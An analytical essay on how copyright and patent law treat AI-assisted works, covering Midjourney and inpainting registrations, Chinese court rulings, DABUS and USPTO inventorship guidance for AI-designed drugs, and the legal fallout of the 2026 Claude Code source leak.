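Kristina Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its pictures with Midjourney, using what they described as "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office first registered the whole book. When it found out about Midjourney, it cancelled that registration and issued a narrower one covering the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the pictures alongside it. The prompting gave Kashtanova no copyright in the individual pictures, so a rival publisher may copy a single unedited picture but may not reprint the pages.

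*A Single Piece of American Cheese* has no text. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, started from a generated picture and altered it by inpainting, which means marking one area of an image and having the model repaint only that area. IP Law Group's *A Landmark Ruling* counts about 35 edits. Invoke claimed Keirsey's decisions about where to repaint and which of the model's attempts to keep, but not the repainted patches.

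The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025, after seeing a video of Keirsey at work. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, reports that the alterations took only ten minutes, which works out at about 17 seconds per edit. Patry also remarks that one might not see much difference between the two versions.

Keirsey's total effort was larger than that. Somebody also had to generate the first picture, record the video and persuade the Office to change its mind, which presumably took more of the company's time than the edits did. Invoke had its own reasons to do this work, and *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) describes the registration as an advertisement as much as a legal development. A firm that copies the method now can skip most of the work of persuading the Office.

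ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on selection, coordination, and arrangement* (2025) objects that inpainting is itself a form of prompting, and that the Office has drawn an artificial line. The line is easier to defend than that, because Keirsey decided which part of the picture would change and which would stay, whereas Allen had to take or leave whole images. But it oddly implies that Allen, after 100 hours of prompting had failed, could perhaps have obtained some copyright in his prize-winning picture by spending ten more minutes repainting parts of it.

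Keirsey's copyright is narrow, and no court has tested it. A competitor could probably reuse a single patch, or use another model to generate a different melting slice of cheese. It could not safely reprint the whole picture, because that would copy the arrangement too. A greeting card company would likely worry most about someone reprinting the whole picture, so even a narrow copyright would give it most of the protection it wants.

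### Prompts as authorship in China

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture that a user named Li had generated with the image model Stable Diffusion. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) reports that Li had sued Liu for publishing it online without permission. The judges found that Li had put in enough intellectual effort by choosing and ordering the prompts and adjusting the settings along the way. On that reasoning, Allen would have had a strong case. The court awarded Li 500 yuan, or about $70. The Fashion Law also cites the law professor Andres Guadamuz, who cautions that other Chinese courts can easily reverse or ignore this court's intellectual property decisions.

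Chinese judges have since asked for better proof. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim by a user who had no original records of making the picture and offered only a later reconstruction. A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, rejected a claim to AI-generated pictures of a chair on similar grounds. Allen might have lost in China after all, because he kept his prompts secret.

This requirement makes false claims harder, which matters if firms are tempted to name people who did nothing as authors. It adds little human work, because image software can save every prompt and setting automatically.

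### Hours spent and protection gained

The Fashion Law's list includes two other American applications. Elisa Shupe produced a novel with ChatGPT and, according to her lawyer, adjusted almost every line. The Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text but not the text itself. Ankit Sahni gave an app one of his own photographs, a second picture to supply the style, and a setting for how strongly to apply it. The Office refused to register the result, *Suryast*, because it could not separate his contribution from the app's. He might do better under the 2025 report if his photograph was still perceptible in the output.

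Only Allen's and Keirsey's times in the table come from published accounts. The others are rough guesses. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, a thousand prompts at a minute each would take about 17 hours.

| Work | Human effort | Approximate time | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* | 624 prompts, then Photoshop edits | More than 100 hours | None registered; edits alone probably eligible |
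| *Zarya of the Dawn*, pictures | Hundreds or thousands of prompts | 5 to 20 hours | None for single unedited pictures |
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, text and layout | Writing and arranging | A few days | Yes |
| Shupe's novel | Edits to almost every line | Tens of hours | Arrangement only |
| *Suryast* | One photograph and two other inputs | Under an hour | None |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | About 35 inpainting edits | 10 minutes | Arrangement only |
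| Li's picture in Beijing | Prompts and settings | A few hours at most | Yes |

Six works are too few for statistics, and lawyers probably hear about unusual cases more than routine ones. Still, the longest effort on a single picture did not lead to registration, while ten minutes of a different kind of effort did. The previous section's greeting card calculation assumed ten minutes of redrawing per design, which looks realistic given Keirsey's registration. At $60 an hour, the redrawing would cost the company $10 per design.

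### Control and paid labour

This mismatch is deliberate. Officials applying a test of control over expression consider whether a person decided what the work looks like, and under *Feist* they must disregard how long it took. The test would therefore preserve a certain amount of paid work only as a side effect.

The side effect existed because controlling a picture used to be slow. An illustrator who wanted a particular expression on a face had to draw it. With better software, control no longer takes as long. In a footnote, the Office points out that Allen's case does not concern the models released since early 2025, which let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. Someone whose model moves the lamp, lowers the ears and removes the cake exactly as told may have more control after five minutes than Allen had after 100 hours. The Office tied its conclusion about prompts to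 the technology of the time, so it could still accept such a person as an author. If it does, the human time needed to qualify will fall as AI gets better, which is the opposite of what a protective rule would have to do.

The rule that people keep rights in their own work within AI output could reduce the time even further. Suppose a card company pays an illustrator for three days to design a cartoon hedgehog, then has a model put the hedgehog into 3,000 cards. Wherever her drawing remains perceptible, the company can probably stop others from copying it. Her skilled work gives the company rights it could not have got in a hedgehog that the model invented, but it may not need her again for years.

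The control test's one merit is that it requires a person whose judgement changes the result, as a meaningful economic role does. But passing the test cannot give that person the bargaining power such a role also needs, because many people could learn to make 35 small edits in ten minutes.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

A lenient threshold like the one the Beijing court applied in 2023 would help Allen, who is also a person trying to earn something from his judgement. Independent artists who work mainly through prompts could stop larger firms from copying their pictures. But the same threshold would let the card company claim copyright in nearly all its output because one employee typed the prompts. The company would then have even less reason to pay an illustrator than it has in the United States.

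A stricter rule might require people to have made most of the visible expression themselves. Each protected picture would then involve hours of drawing, which could noticeably affect employment wherever firms need exclusive rights. Firms would also have more reason to give up copyright or lie about their methods, and examiners would have to judge how much of the expression a person made, which they cannot see in the finished picture. Artists who use AI for part of their work would lose protection too, as companies would.

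The American position is strict about prompts and lenient about edits. The leniency matters more for keeping people employed, because a firm will always choose the cheapest way to qualify for copyright. Excluding prompts still gives clients who want strong rights in a character or a face a reason to commission a drawing, but that is a modest amount of work compared with what illustrators did before.

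### The four conditions

The United States denies copyright to pictures that people shaped only through prompting. China has not clearly done the same. A Beijing court accepted prompts and settings as enough human work, though users there now have to prove what they did.

It is uncertain how many firms need the protection. The Office reported hundreds of AI-related registrations in January 2025 and thousands a year later, in its filing in Colorado. So some applicants want the certificate, though they are few compared with all those who apply each year. Allen sued to get it, but he was preparing to sell oil-print reproductions of his picture while it was still unregistered, according to 404 Media's *Creator of Infamous AI Painting Tells Court He's a Real Artist*.

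The requirement for substantial human work fails on present evidence. Ten minutes of edits secured a registration, and a firm that only needs to stop wholesale copying has little reason to pay for more human work. A court could still decide that such edits deserve no copyright protection, but Allen is asking the court in his case to lower the threshold.

Allen works for himself and would keep whatever the copyright earned. Keirsey ran the company that would benefit. An employee who made the same 35 edits would normally own none of the result, and her employer could easily find someone else to make them.

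## Patents: the human inventor who must be named

American patent law appears to require more of people than copyright law does. Ten minutes of edits were enough to secure a copyright in a picture of melting cheese, but a patent requires an inventor who had the complete invention in mind. Many firms also depend more on their patents than the greeting card company would on its copyrights. A drug company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars bringing a medicine to market, and a competitor can usually work out what is in the pill, so the company has a strong reason to meet the legal requirements for human inventors.

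### Why an American inventor must be a person

In July 2019, two months after he tried to register a picture his machine had made, Stephen Thaler applied for two American patents. One was for a food container with fractal walls, and the other was for a light that flashes to attract attention in an emergency. He listed DABUS as the only inventor. American law requires each inventor to sign a statement, so Thaler signed one on the machine's behalf and attached a document transferring its rights to himself. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treated the applications as incomplete because they didn't name a valid inventor.

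The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Judge Stark's opinion relied almost entirely on the wording of the statute. Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered something, or the individuals if several did so together. The Act doesn't define "individual", but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that the word means a human being in a federal statute unless Congress indicates otherwise. Stark found no such indication. Where the Act requires inventors to state that they believe they are the original inventor, it uses "himself or herself" and does not add "itself". Congress uses broader words, such as "whoever", when it wants to include companies.

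Thaler pointed to a provision under which an invention cannot be denied a patent because of how it was made. Stark replied that this provision is about obviousness and means only that an invention found through routine experiments may still be patented. Thaler also argued that patents for AI inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. The court called this argument speculative and said it could not override the statute's clear text in any case.

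This is a firmer basis than the copyright rule has, because the D.C. Circuit had no statutory definition of "author" to rely on. Congress could still change the definition of "inventor", since the Federal Circuit did not suggest that the Constitution requires inventors to be human.

The decision leaves most real cases open, because the court said it was not ruling on inventions that people make with AI's help. The court also did not examine whether DABUS had really worked alone, because the USPTO did not dispute Thaler's account.

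### Conception and testing

When people invent something with AI, who counts as an inventor depends mainly on conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in a person's mind. The idea is complete when someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. A goal or a research plan is not enough. Building and testing the invention, which lawyers call reduction to practice, does not normally make anyone an inventor.

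*AI Is Inventing Molecules* (Goldstein and Holman, 2026) gives the example of AZT, an early HIV drug. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT against the virus but did not know whether it would work in patients. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health then confirmed its antiviral activity. In 1994, the Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists were the inventors because their idea was already complete, and that the government researchers had only confirmed it.

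An AI system that proposes molecules therefore takes over the part of drug discovery that earns inventorship. People still make and test the molecules, but most of that work does not count toward inventorship under patent law.

### The 2024 and 2025 policies

In February 2024 the agency told examiners how to deal with this. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about an artificial lens for the eye. Under the three Pannu factors, each joint inventor must:

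1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the field to the real inventors.

Courts use these factors to decide which members of a team are inventors, and a person must meet all of them to qualify. The USPTO extended them to one person working with a machine. It required at least one human to have contributed significantly to each of the patent's claims, the numbered statements at the end that define what its owner can stop others from doing. If nobody had contributed significantly to a claim, the applicant had to amend or drop it.

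The USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance on 28 November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the Pannu factors for joint inventorship only between people. An AI system is not a person, so it cannot be a joint inventor with the researcher who uses it. The agency compares AI to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and holds that a system may "generate ideas" and still be a tool. When a researcher uses AI without other people's involvement, the only inventorship question is whether she conceived the invention.

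Neither policy binds the courts, which may apply the statute in their own way.

### One chemist under both policies

Suppose a chemist wants a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. She gives this goal to a commercial AI system, which proposes a molecule nobody has described before. She recognises that the molecule is promising, makes it in her laboratory and finds that it works.

Under the 2024 policy she would have had a weak claim to be the inventor. Giving an AI system a problem did not count as conception, though wording the prompt to draw out a particular solution could have counted as a significant contribution. Recognising the value of the output was not necessarily enough, especially if any competent chemist would have seen it. Testing alone was not necessarily enough either. Her best argument would have been an exception for unpredictable fields, where a successful experiment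 may complete the idea. Drug chemistry is often unpredictable, so the USPTO might have accepted her as the inventor if the experiment had done more than confirm the AI system's prediction.

A researcher who uses AI to find a molecule has a much safer claim to be an inventor if she changes its structure. In the USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a hypothetical example that accompanied the 2024 guidance, an AI system scores about 20,000 known compounds by how strongly they should bind to a mutated protein. A professor and a postdoctoral researcher synthesize the top six. The best one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects, so they redesign its structure. Both are inventors of the redesigned compound. The colleague who ran the software is not, because he only entered data in the required format and sorted the results. Neither is the data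 scientist who trained the system for general use.

In a second version of the example, the professor and the colleague build a new AI system specifically to design this kind of drug. She specifies five properties the drug should have, he trains the system to optimise them, and the system outputs a new molecule, which nobody alters. The USPTO still regarded both as inventors, because they had built the system to solve this problem.

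The chemist with the commercial system fits neither version, because she didn't change the molecule or build the machine. As general-purpose systems improve, more researchers will likely be in her position.

The 2025 notice contains no worked examples. Before running the system, the chemist had a research plan, which is not conception. After reading the output, she knew the exact structure and could describe it in detail, as an inventor must. If a colleague had given her the structure, the colleague would have been the inventor. But the USPTO treats the system as a tool, and does not explain whether a person who receives a complete idea from a tool has conceived it.

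Two older decisions that Goldstein and Holman discuss could support opposite answers. In *MacMillan v. Moffett*, the researcher who first confirmed that a compound was active was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived its structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had conceived the active compound before, and the researcher who picked it out from several candidates was its inventor. If conception can happen only in a human mind, nobody conceived the chemist's molecule before she did, and she resembles the researcher in *Bergendahl*. Refusing to recognise machine inventors would then make it easier for her to qualify as an inventor. A court might instead decide that she only confirmed that the machine was right and, like the researcher in *MacMillan*, is not the inventor.

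Bloomberg Law's *How Do You Characterize AI's Contributions in Drug Discovery?* objects that the current guidance ignores differences between AI models. These differences matter for inventorship because a chemist must still devise any new structure when a system scores known compounds, but may have nothing left to devise when it generates structures.

Read literally, the 2025 standard is stricter for a person working alone, because she must have conceived the complete invention, whereas a significant contribution used to be enough. In practice, it will probably be easier to meet, because examiners have little reason to ask whether she did.

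### What examiners check

Under both policies, examiners presume that the people named on the application are the real inventors. Under the 2025 notice, examiners have only one AI-related ground for rejecting an application, which is that it lists a machine as an inventor. An applicant whose foreign filing named both a person and a machine can leave the machine off the American form and proceed.

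The 2024 guidance at least drew attention to the problem. The USPTO told patent lawyers they could ask clients whether and how they had used AI. It reminded applicants of their duty to disclose evidence that a machine had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. It also reminded examiners that they could demand information if they had reason for doubt. These general duties and powers still exist, but the agency has withdrawn its advice on applying them to AI. Even in 2024, it expected applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship.

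This leaves plenty of room for nominal inventors. A patent application describes a molecule and how to make it, and an examiner cannot tell from the description who thought of it. A laboratory director can study the machine's output for an afternoon and describe it as precisely as if the idea had been hers. Inventors who knowingly lie in their signed statements risk a fine or up to five years in prison, which presumably deters some fraud. The threat does less to deter someone who sincerely believes she invented what her software generated. Goldstein and Holman warn that patents may rest on "intentionally—or, at best, wishfully—misleading information" about what the AI did.

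The lack of checking also makes the rule's effects hard to measure. The Copyright Office can count AI-related registrations because applicants must disclose AI-generated material, but patent applicants have no general duty to declare that they used AI. Counting the inventors on each patent would not show the effects either, because a chemist who devised a molecule herself and one who approved a machine's suggestion both count as one inventor. A firm could also replace most of a research team without changing the number of names on its patents.

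### Who could challenge a false inventor

The most likely challenger is a competitor that the patent owner has sued. It has money at stake and can use the lawsuit to demand laboratory notebooks, prompts and emails that no examiner saw.

A recent case about deck railings shows how such a challenge can succeed, although it involved no AI. Fortress Iron sued a rival, Digger Specialties, for infringing two patents that named two Fortress employees as inventors. *Federal Circuit Affirms District Court's Invalidation of Patents* (Capitanelli, Bazrod and Puknys, 2026) reports that Digger discovered Fortress had left out two other inventors, who worked for Fortress's manufacturer. The law allows owners to correct such mistakes, but everyone concerned must receive notice and a chance to be heard, and Fortress could not find one of the omitted inventors. On 2 April, the Federal Circuit held the patents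 invalid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026).

Goldstein and Holman think AI could create a worse form of the same problem. They argue that if a machine contributed significantly to the conception, the list of inventors is wrong, and the owner cannot correct it because the law does not allow a machine to be named. But *Fortress Iron* does not apply as directly as they suggest. Fortress had left out people whom the law recognises as inventors. Since an inventor must be an individual, a patent that leaves out an AI system has not omitted an inventor. A rival would do better to argue that neither the named person nor any other human conceived the invention. If the court agreed, the patent would still fail, because the owner would have no one else to name.

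Goldstein and Holman cite no decision in which a court or the USPTO's appeal board invalidated a patent because an AI system conceived the invention. Writing in mid-2026, they treat such challenges as inevitable but still to come. Patent disputes often arise years after filing, so inventions made with the most capable recent systems have had little time to reach court.

Investors may react before the courts do. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that uncertainty about who contributed what is a separate patent risk that valuations of AI-assisted inventions should reflect. A buyer who follows this advice will pay less for a patent when the seller has no evidence of human conception, which gives firms a financial reason to keep good records. They have a reason to hire more chemists only if those records would otherwise show that people contributed too little.

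### Who can be named on an AI-designed drug

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both an enzyme to target, called TNIK, and a molecule to block it. According to Goldstein and Holman, researchers specified which parts of TNIK to target. The system then generated candidate structures and optimised them for binding strength, novelty and suitability as medicines, and people made and tested the results. The drug has since reached Phase II trials, which test whether a treatment works in patients.

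Any American patent on the molecule must name at least one person as an inventor and cannot name the AI system, regardless of who or what devised the molecule. Goldstein and Holman suspect that the researchers' idea may have been incomplete until the AI system supplied the structure, though they stress that they don't have all the facts and are not giving a legal opinion. The researchers contributed more than the hypothetical chemist because they chose where on the protein the molecule should bind. Under the 2024 policy, people who had adapted the system to this problem might also have qualified as inventors.

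The people responsible for DN1, an experimental antibiotic, might find it harder to qualify as inventors. An AI system generated nearly thirty million structures and filtered them, and the researchers arrived at 22 compounds to make and test. DN1 was highly active against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections. The researchers had set the criteria, but they did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it.

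Tencent's protein-design system, ORI, reportedly went further by proposing enzymes, having them made and tested, and using the results to improve its next designs. One of its enzymes stayed active at about 85 °C. If such systems become common, people may have little part even in routine testing, and it will be harder to find someone on the project who did any of the inventing.

### DABUS in other countries

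Thaler filed similar patent applications in many countries, most of which refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. They differed more on whether he could name himself as the inventor.

In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person. Thaler also argued that he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine, DABUS. The court rejected this argument because owning a machine does not give title to the inventions it generates. But it added that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. British patent law has no equivalent of section 9(3), the copyright provision on computer-generated works. A British firm may therefore own the copyright in a picture that a machine made alone, but not a patent on a machine's invention unless someone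 can claim to have devised it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more accommodating to Thaler. In June 2024 it too held that only people can be inventors, but it allowed an application for the food container that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. Because the added words had no legal effect, they were no reason to refuse the application. The court did not think that any existing system searched for inventions without human preparation or influence, and it required a human contribution that had substantially influenced the result. Like the Indian Registrar, who searched for the "mastermind" behind Thaler's picture, the court found a person to credit even though Thaler insisted that the machine had done everything.

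Japan's patent office asked Thaler to name a human inventor and dismissed his application when he refused. The Tokyo District Court upheld the dismissal in May 2024, as did the Intellectual Property High Court in January 2025. Both courts read the Patent Act as covering only inventions by people and left any change to the legislature.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) records further refusals by the European Patent Office and in Australia, where an appeal court overturned an earlier ruling for Thaler. South Africa granted him a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine applications the way American or European offices do.

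None of the British, German or Japanese decisions would stop a company from getting a patent if it named one of its scientists as the inventor and could point to something she had contributed. Thaler lost in Britain, Japan and the United States because he would not claim to be the inventor himself.

### Should the law stop separating the contributions?

Mukherjee and Chang think that after a researcher has worked with a modern AI system for weeks, nobody may be able to say where an idea began, which leaves courts asking a question with no usable answer. They argue that these systems respond unpredictably, change course as a user works with them, and adapt to new contexts. They propose "functional equivalence", under which, when reasonable records cannot establish who contributed what, the law would treat human and machine contributions as equivalent in assigning rights. They do not claim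 that machines have the moral standing of people. In patent law, their rule would recognise as inventor the person who directed the process and reduced the invention to practice, even if the AI had supplied the decisive insight.

The proposal would make patents more secure, because a rival could no longer invalidate a valuable patent by finding a message showing that the idea for the molecule first came from an AI. Firms would also have less reason to exaggerate what their scientists did. The proposal would openly permit what the USPTO's presumption already allows in most cases.

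Mukherjee and Chang justify their rule by the difficulty of tracing contributions. That argument works best for long collaborations. It is much weaker for the lung-drug chemist, whose software can save every prompt and answer, because those records would show that the machine supplied the entire structure. Their version for patents would credit a human even when the tracing is easy, which needs a separate justification, such as the value of encouraging people to develop and disclose AI inventions.

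The proposal would help human workers only a little. By giving weight to reduction to practice, it might credit some of the laboratory work that the law now disregards. But lawyers can complete reduction to practice on paper by filing an application that describes the invention fully enough for others to make and use it, and robots can increasingly do the physical version. That leaves humans to direct the process, and one scientist can direct many AI projects.

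Goldstein and Holman, both patent lawyers, would go further and stop requiring inventors' names. They want Congress to replace "individual" with "inventive entity", abolish the inventor's statement, and let whoever owns an invention apply for the patent. They fear that insecure patents will otherwise discourage investment in new drugs and push companies towards secrecy. They considered a smaller reform that would stop courts from cancelling patents because of an AI contribution, but rejected it because it might tempt people to overstate their own role. Their proposal would reflect where inventions come from more accurately than the present system does. It would also remove any need for a human contribution, so it would suit a patient who wants new drugs quickly better than a chemist who hopes patent law will protect her job.

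### The four conditions

Under American law, an invention that no human conceived cannot be patented, and British, German and Japanese law also require a human inventor. Enforcement is weak wherever officials simply accept the names on the form, though a rival in a lawsuit has a strong incentive to check whether the people named are the real inventors.

Many firms need patent protection, and drug companies need it more than almost any others. Some firms have partial alternatives. A manufacturer can sometimes keep a process secret, and American regulators give the maker of a new chemical drug about five years in which generic competitors cannot rely on its trial data, even if an AI invented the drug. Neither is a close substitute for a twenty-year patent on a successful medicine.

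Meeting the human-inventor requirement takes little human work compared with developing a drug. One scientist is enough if she conceived everything in the claims. Laboratory tests and clinical trials employ far more people, but companies run them to find out whether the drug works and to give regulators the proof they demand. Companies would still run them if the law accepted machine inventors.

A court could make the requirement stricter by striking down a patent whose named inventor merely accepted a molecule proposed by a machine. Companies would then have reason to pay chemists to redesign what the machine proposes, as the professor and her colleague did in the USPTO's example. A token change would be less useful here than the small edits were to the cheese picture, because a patent on a slightly altered molecule may not stop a rival from selling the original. The chemist would need to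 improve the molecule or contribute to a claim broad enough to cover both versions. Her role would be economically meaningful because her judgement would change the result and few people could replace her.

Even if a human inventor must be named, the inventor's employer would probably get most of the money. In the United States, patent rights belong first to the inventor, unlike the copyright in an employee's work. But this gives employees little bargaining power, because research contracts usually require them to assign future inventions to their employer. Germany and Japan give employed inventors a legal right to compensation, so being named there can be worth real money. Someone who is named but did not make the invention could receive just as much if nobody finds out.

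## Software: the leaked Claude Code source

Software companies have several substitutes for copyright, whereas drug companies have no close substitute for a patent. An accident tested some of these substitutes on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Source code is the version of a program that people can read and edit, and companies that sell software usually keep it private. Anthropic relied on copyright to get copies removed, although its staff had said publicly that Claude wrote nearly all the company's code.

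### The leak, the takedowns and the rewrite

Programmers download Claude Code from a public registry. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) explains that a routine update included an internal debugging file that pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed the leak. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026) gives the most precise count, about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines.

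The leaked code was the software around the Claude model. This software gathers the relevant context, gives the model tools and turns a request into a series of actions. The code also contained dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet released. Some later reports wrongly described it as the code of the model itself.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the release process had a few manual steps and that the team had got one wrong. Anthropic responded by automating more of the process.

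Anthropic also sent GitHub a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask a website to remove copies without going to court. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub as having acted against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories" (project folders), which headlines misreported as 8,100 notices. According to Analytics Insight, the repository Anthropic named was connected to the company's own public Claude Code repository, so GitHub also disabled legitimate copies of material it had deliberately published. Anthropic soon withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 copies of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s figure of more than 8,000 removed copies and adaptations, which probably includes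 many repositories that never held the leaked code.

Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. Accounts differ on whether Jin started before or after the first takedowns. The *Journal*, as quoted on Slashdot, reports that the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. The rewrite, called Claw-Code, collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub in a day. It was still online a month later, when Jenkins (2026) reviewed the affair in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

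### Did Anthropic own the code?

A few months before the leak, Cherny had written that "pretty much 100%" of his team's code came from Claude Code and Anthropic's model Opus 4.5. He no longer made even small edits by hand, and he had submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before. Mike Krieger, the chief product officer, had said that Claude was writing Anthropic's products entirely. If the Copyright Office is right that prompts alone do not make someone an author, these statements suggest that much of the leaked code may have had no copyright.

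They do not prove it. *Will Anthropic stop boasting its “100% vibe coded” computer programs*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, says it is unclear whether AI wrote all 512,000 lines. Claude Code had been on the market for about a year, so some of the code may date from when engineers still wrote more of it themselves. Jenkins cites a lower figure, around 90%.

The takedown did not settle the question, because GitHub does not investigate who wrote a program before removing a copy. Jenkins reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025. Someone who thinks a notice is wrong can object, and GitHub then normally restores the copy within 14 business days unless the sender sues. Anthropic would have had to prove its authorship only in such a lawsuit. A company can therefore get some of the benefit of copyright in AI-written code by claiming it, as long as nobody with a copy wants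 to fight in court.

### Shrinking copyright and the case for human design

Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. In *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026), Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that the Copyright Office's view has caused a "copyright contraction," in which fewer programs qualify for copyright as more firms work this way, and those that do qualify get less protection.

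Lee thinks the courts should be more generous, following older cases about selection and arrangement. Someone who decides how to divide a program into modules, or what its users see on the screen, would be an author even if an AI system wrote every line. The copyright would be thin, stopping only nearly identical copies. If that proved inadequate, Congress could create a separate, limited right for vibe-coded programs. Lee expects the proposal to encourage firms to employ human creators rather than automate programming completely.

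Other lawyers also think AI-assisted code can contain human authorship. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026), Michael Justus applies the Office's rules on human changes and arrangement to software, and adds that a firm may be able to protect its written specifications and designs. Arranging only two or three pieces of AI-written code, or combining them in a standard way, may not be enough. Registering code is as simple as registering pictures, but proving in court that a rival had copied the human part would be much harder.

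Copyright in the specifications gives a firm only limited protection. A firm can own the copyright in a design document without owning the code that an AI system produced from it, and a rival who has the code may not need the document.

Sena Evren, who writes a newsletter on the law of AI products, gives a typical example. A programmer asks Claude Code for a module that limits how often customers can call a service. Claude Code plans the work, writes five files and revises them twice. The programmer reviews the result, runs the tests and accepts it. Evren thinks people probably have copyright in modules they substantially redirected, but probably not in code they accepted unchanged, and that the cases in between are very uncertain. By that standard, Cherny's statement that he made no edits by hand would not settle the question, because he could have rejected a design and told Claude to restructure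 it. But the Office treated Jason Allen's hundreds of rejections and new prompts as evidence that he lacked control over his picture. Software engineers can at least specify the structure in more detail than Allen could, and test whether they got it.

No American court appears to have ruled on how much human direction gives someone copyright in AI-written code. Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* states that largely vibe-coded software has no protection, but the decision it cites, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture for which nobody claimed any human contribution. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not settle the question either when it ruled in September 2026 against programmers who had sued over the use of their public code to train GitHub's coding assistant. As Mullin (2026) explains in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, the case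 concerned a narrow provision of the DMCA. It did not address who owns the assistant's output.

The position in the European Union is similar. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which member states agreed that purely AI-generated work has no copyright, but that work with significant human input can qualify for it.

### Why firms let AI write the code anyway

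Uncertainty about copyright does not seem to have slowed the industry. Guadamuz reports that AI wrote 75% of Google's new code in 2026, up from 25% in 2024, and about 80% of OpenAI's. One estimate for the whole industry is around 50%. Companies that sell AI have reason to advertise high numbers, and surveys often don't separate code that AI wrote from code it helped someone write. Guadamuz notes that even if the true share were only a quarter, the copyright in a great deal of commercial software would be doubtful.

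Copyright in software used to cost nothing extra, because somebody had to write the program anyway and the employer got the copyright as a by-product. *When Code Writes Itself*, by the lawyers Tsang, Patel and Hayes, points out that copyright may now require additional human work, so a firm has to decide whether it is worth the money. If Cherny had spent twenty minutes restructuring each of his 27 changes by hand, it would have taken nine hours and left him no time for anything else. A firm might get by with much less human work, perhaps one engineer who designs the overall structure, but then it would have only a thin copyright.

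That copyright would also be less useful than it once was. Copyright protects code, not what the code does, so a rival has always been free to write its own program that does the same thing. This used to take a team of programmers a long time, but Jin did it in one night. To avoid accusations of copying, firms traditionally had one group study a program and describe what it did, while a second group that had never seen the code wrote a new version. Jenkins doubts that an AI rewrite is independent in this way and thinks Claw-Code may infringe if the original code was copyrighted, but no court has tested this.

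The same technique works on code that people wrote. Early in 2026 a developer used Claude to rewrite chardet, which detects the character encoding of text files, and released the new version under a more permissive licence. The open-source community argued over whether this was allowed, and Evren reports no clear resolution. If such rewrites are lawful, a firm will gain little protection by paying people to write its code by hand.

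### Secrecy, contracts, hosting, speed and brand

Firms can protect AI-written code as a trade secret, which needs no human author, if they take reasonable care to keep it confidential. This protection was imperfect for Anthropic even before the leak, because outside developers had already worked out parts of Claude Code from the version on their own computers. The leak made the code public, and Venable warns that removing copies doesn't restore secrecy. Courts may find that wide disclosure has ended trade secret protection. Avery Williams, a lawyer quoted in *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software’s Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026), says that copyright used to be the fallback after such an accident, but that this "goes away if AI wrote the software".

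AI makes it harder to claim that code is secret. A firm that sends its code to a public chatbot may have trouble persuading a judge that it kept the code confidential. Another lawyer in Jahner's article suggests that a rival's expert witness could prompt a chatbot until it produced nearly identical code, and then argue that the code was never much of a secret. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* concludes that firms can probably no longer protect software just by keeping its source code secret. That goes too far, since Anthropic's models never left the company's servers and stayed secret. The code that leaked belonged to a program that every customer had to download.

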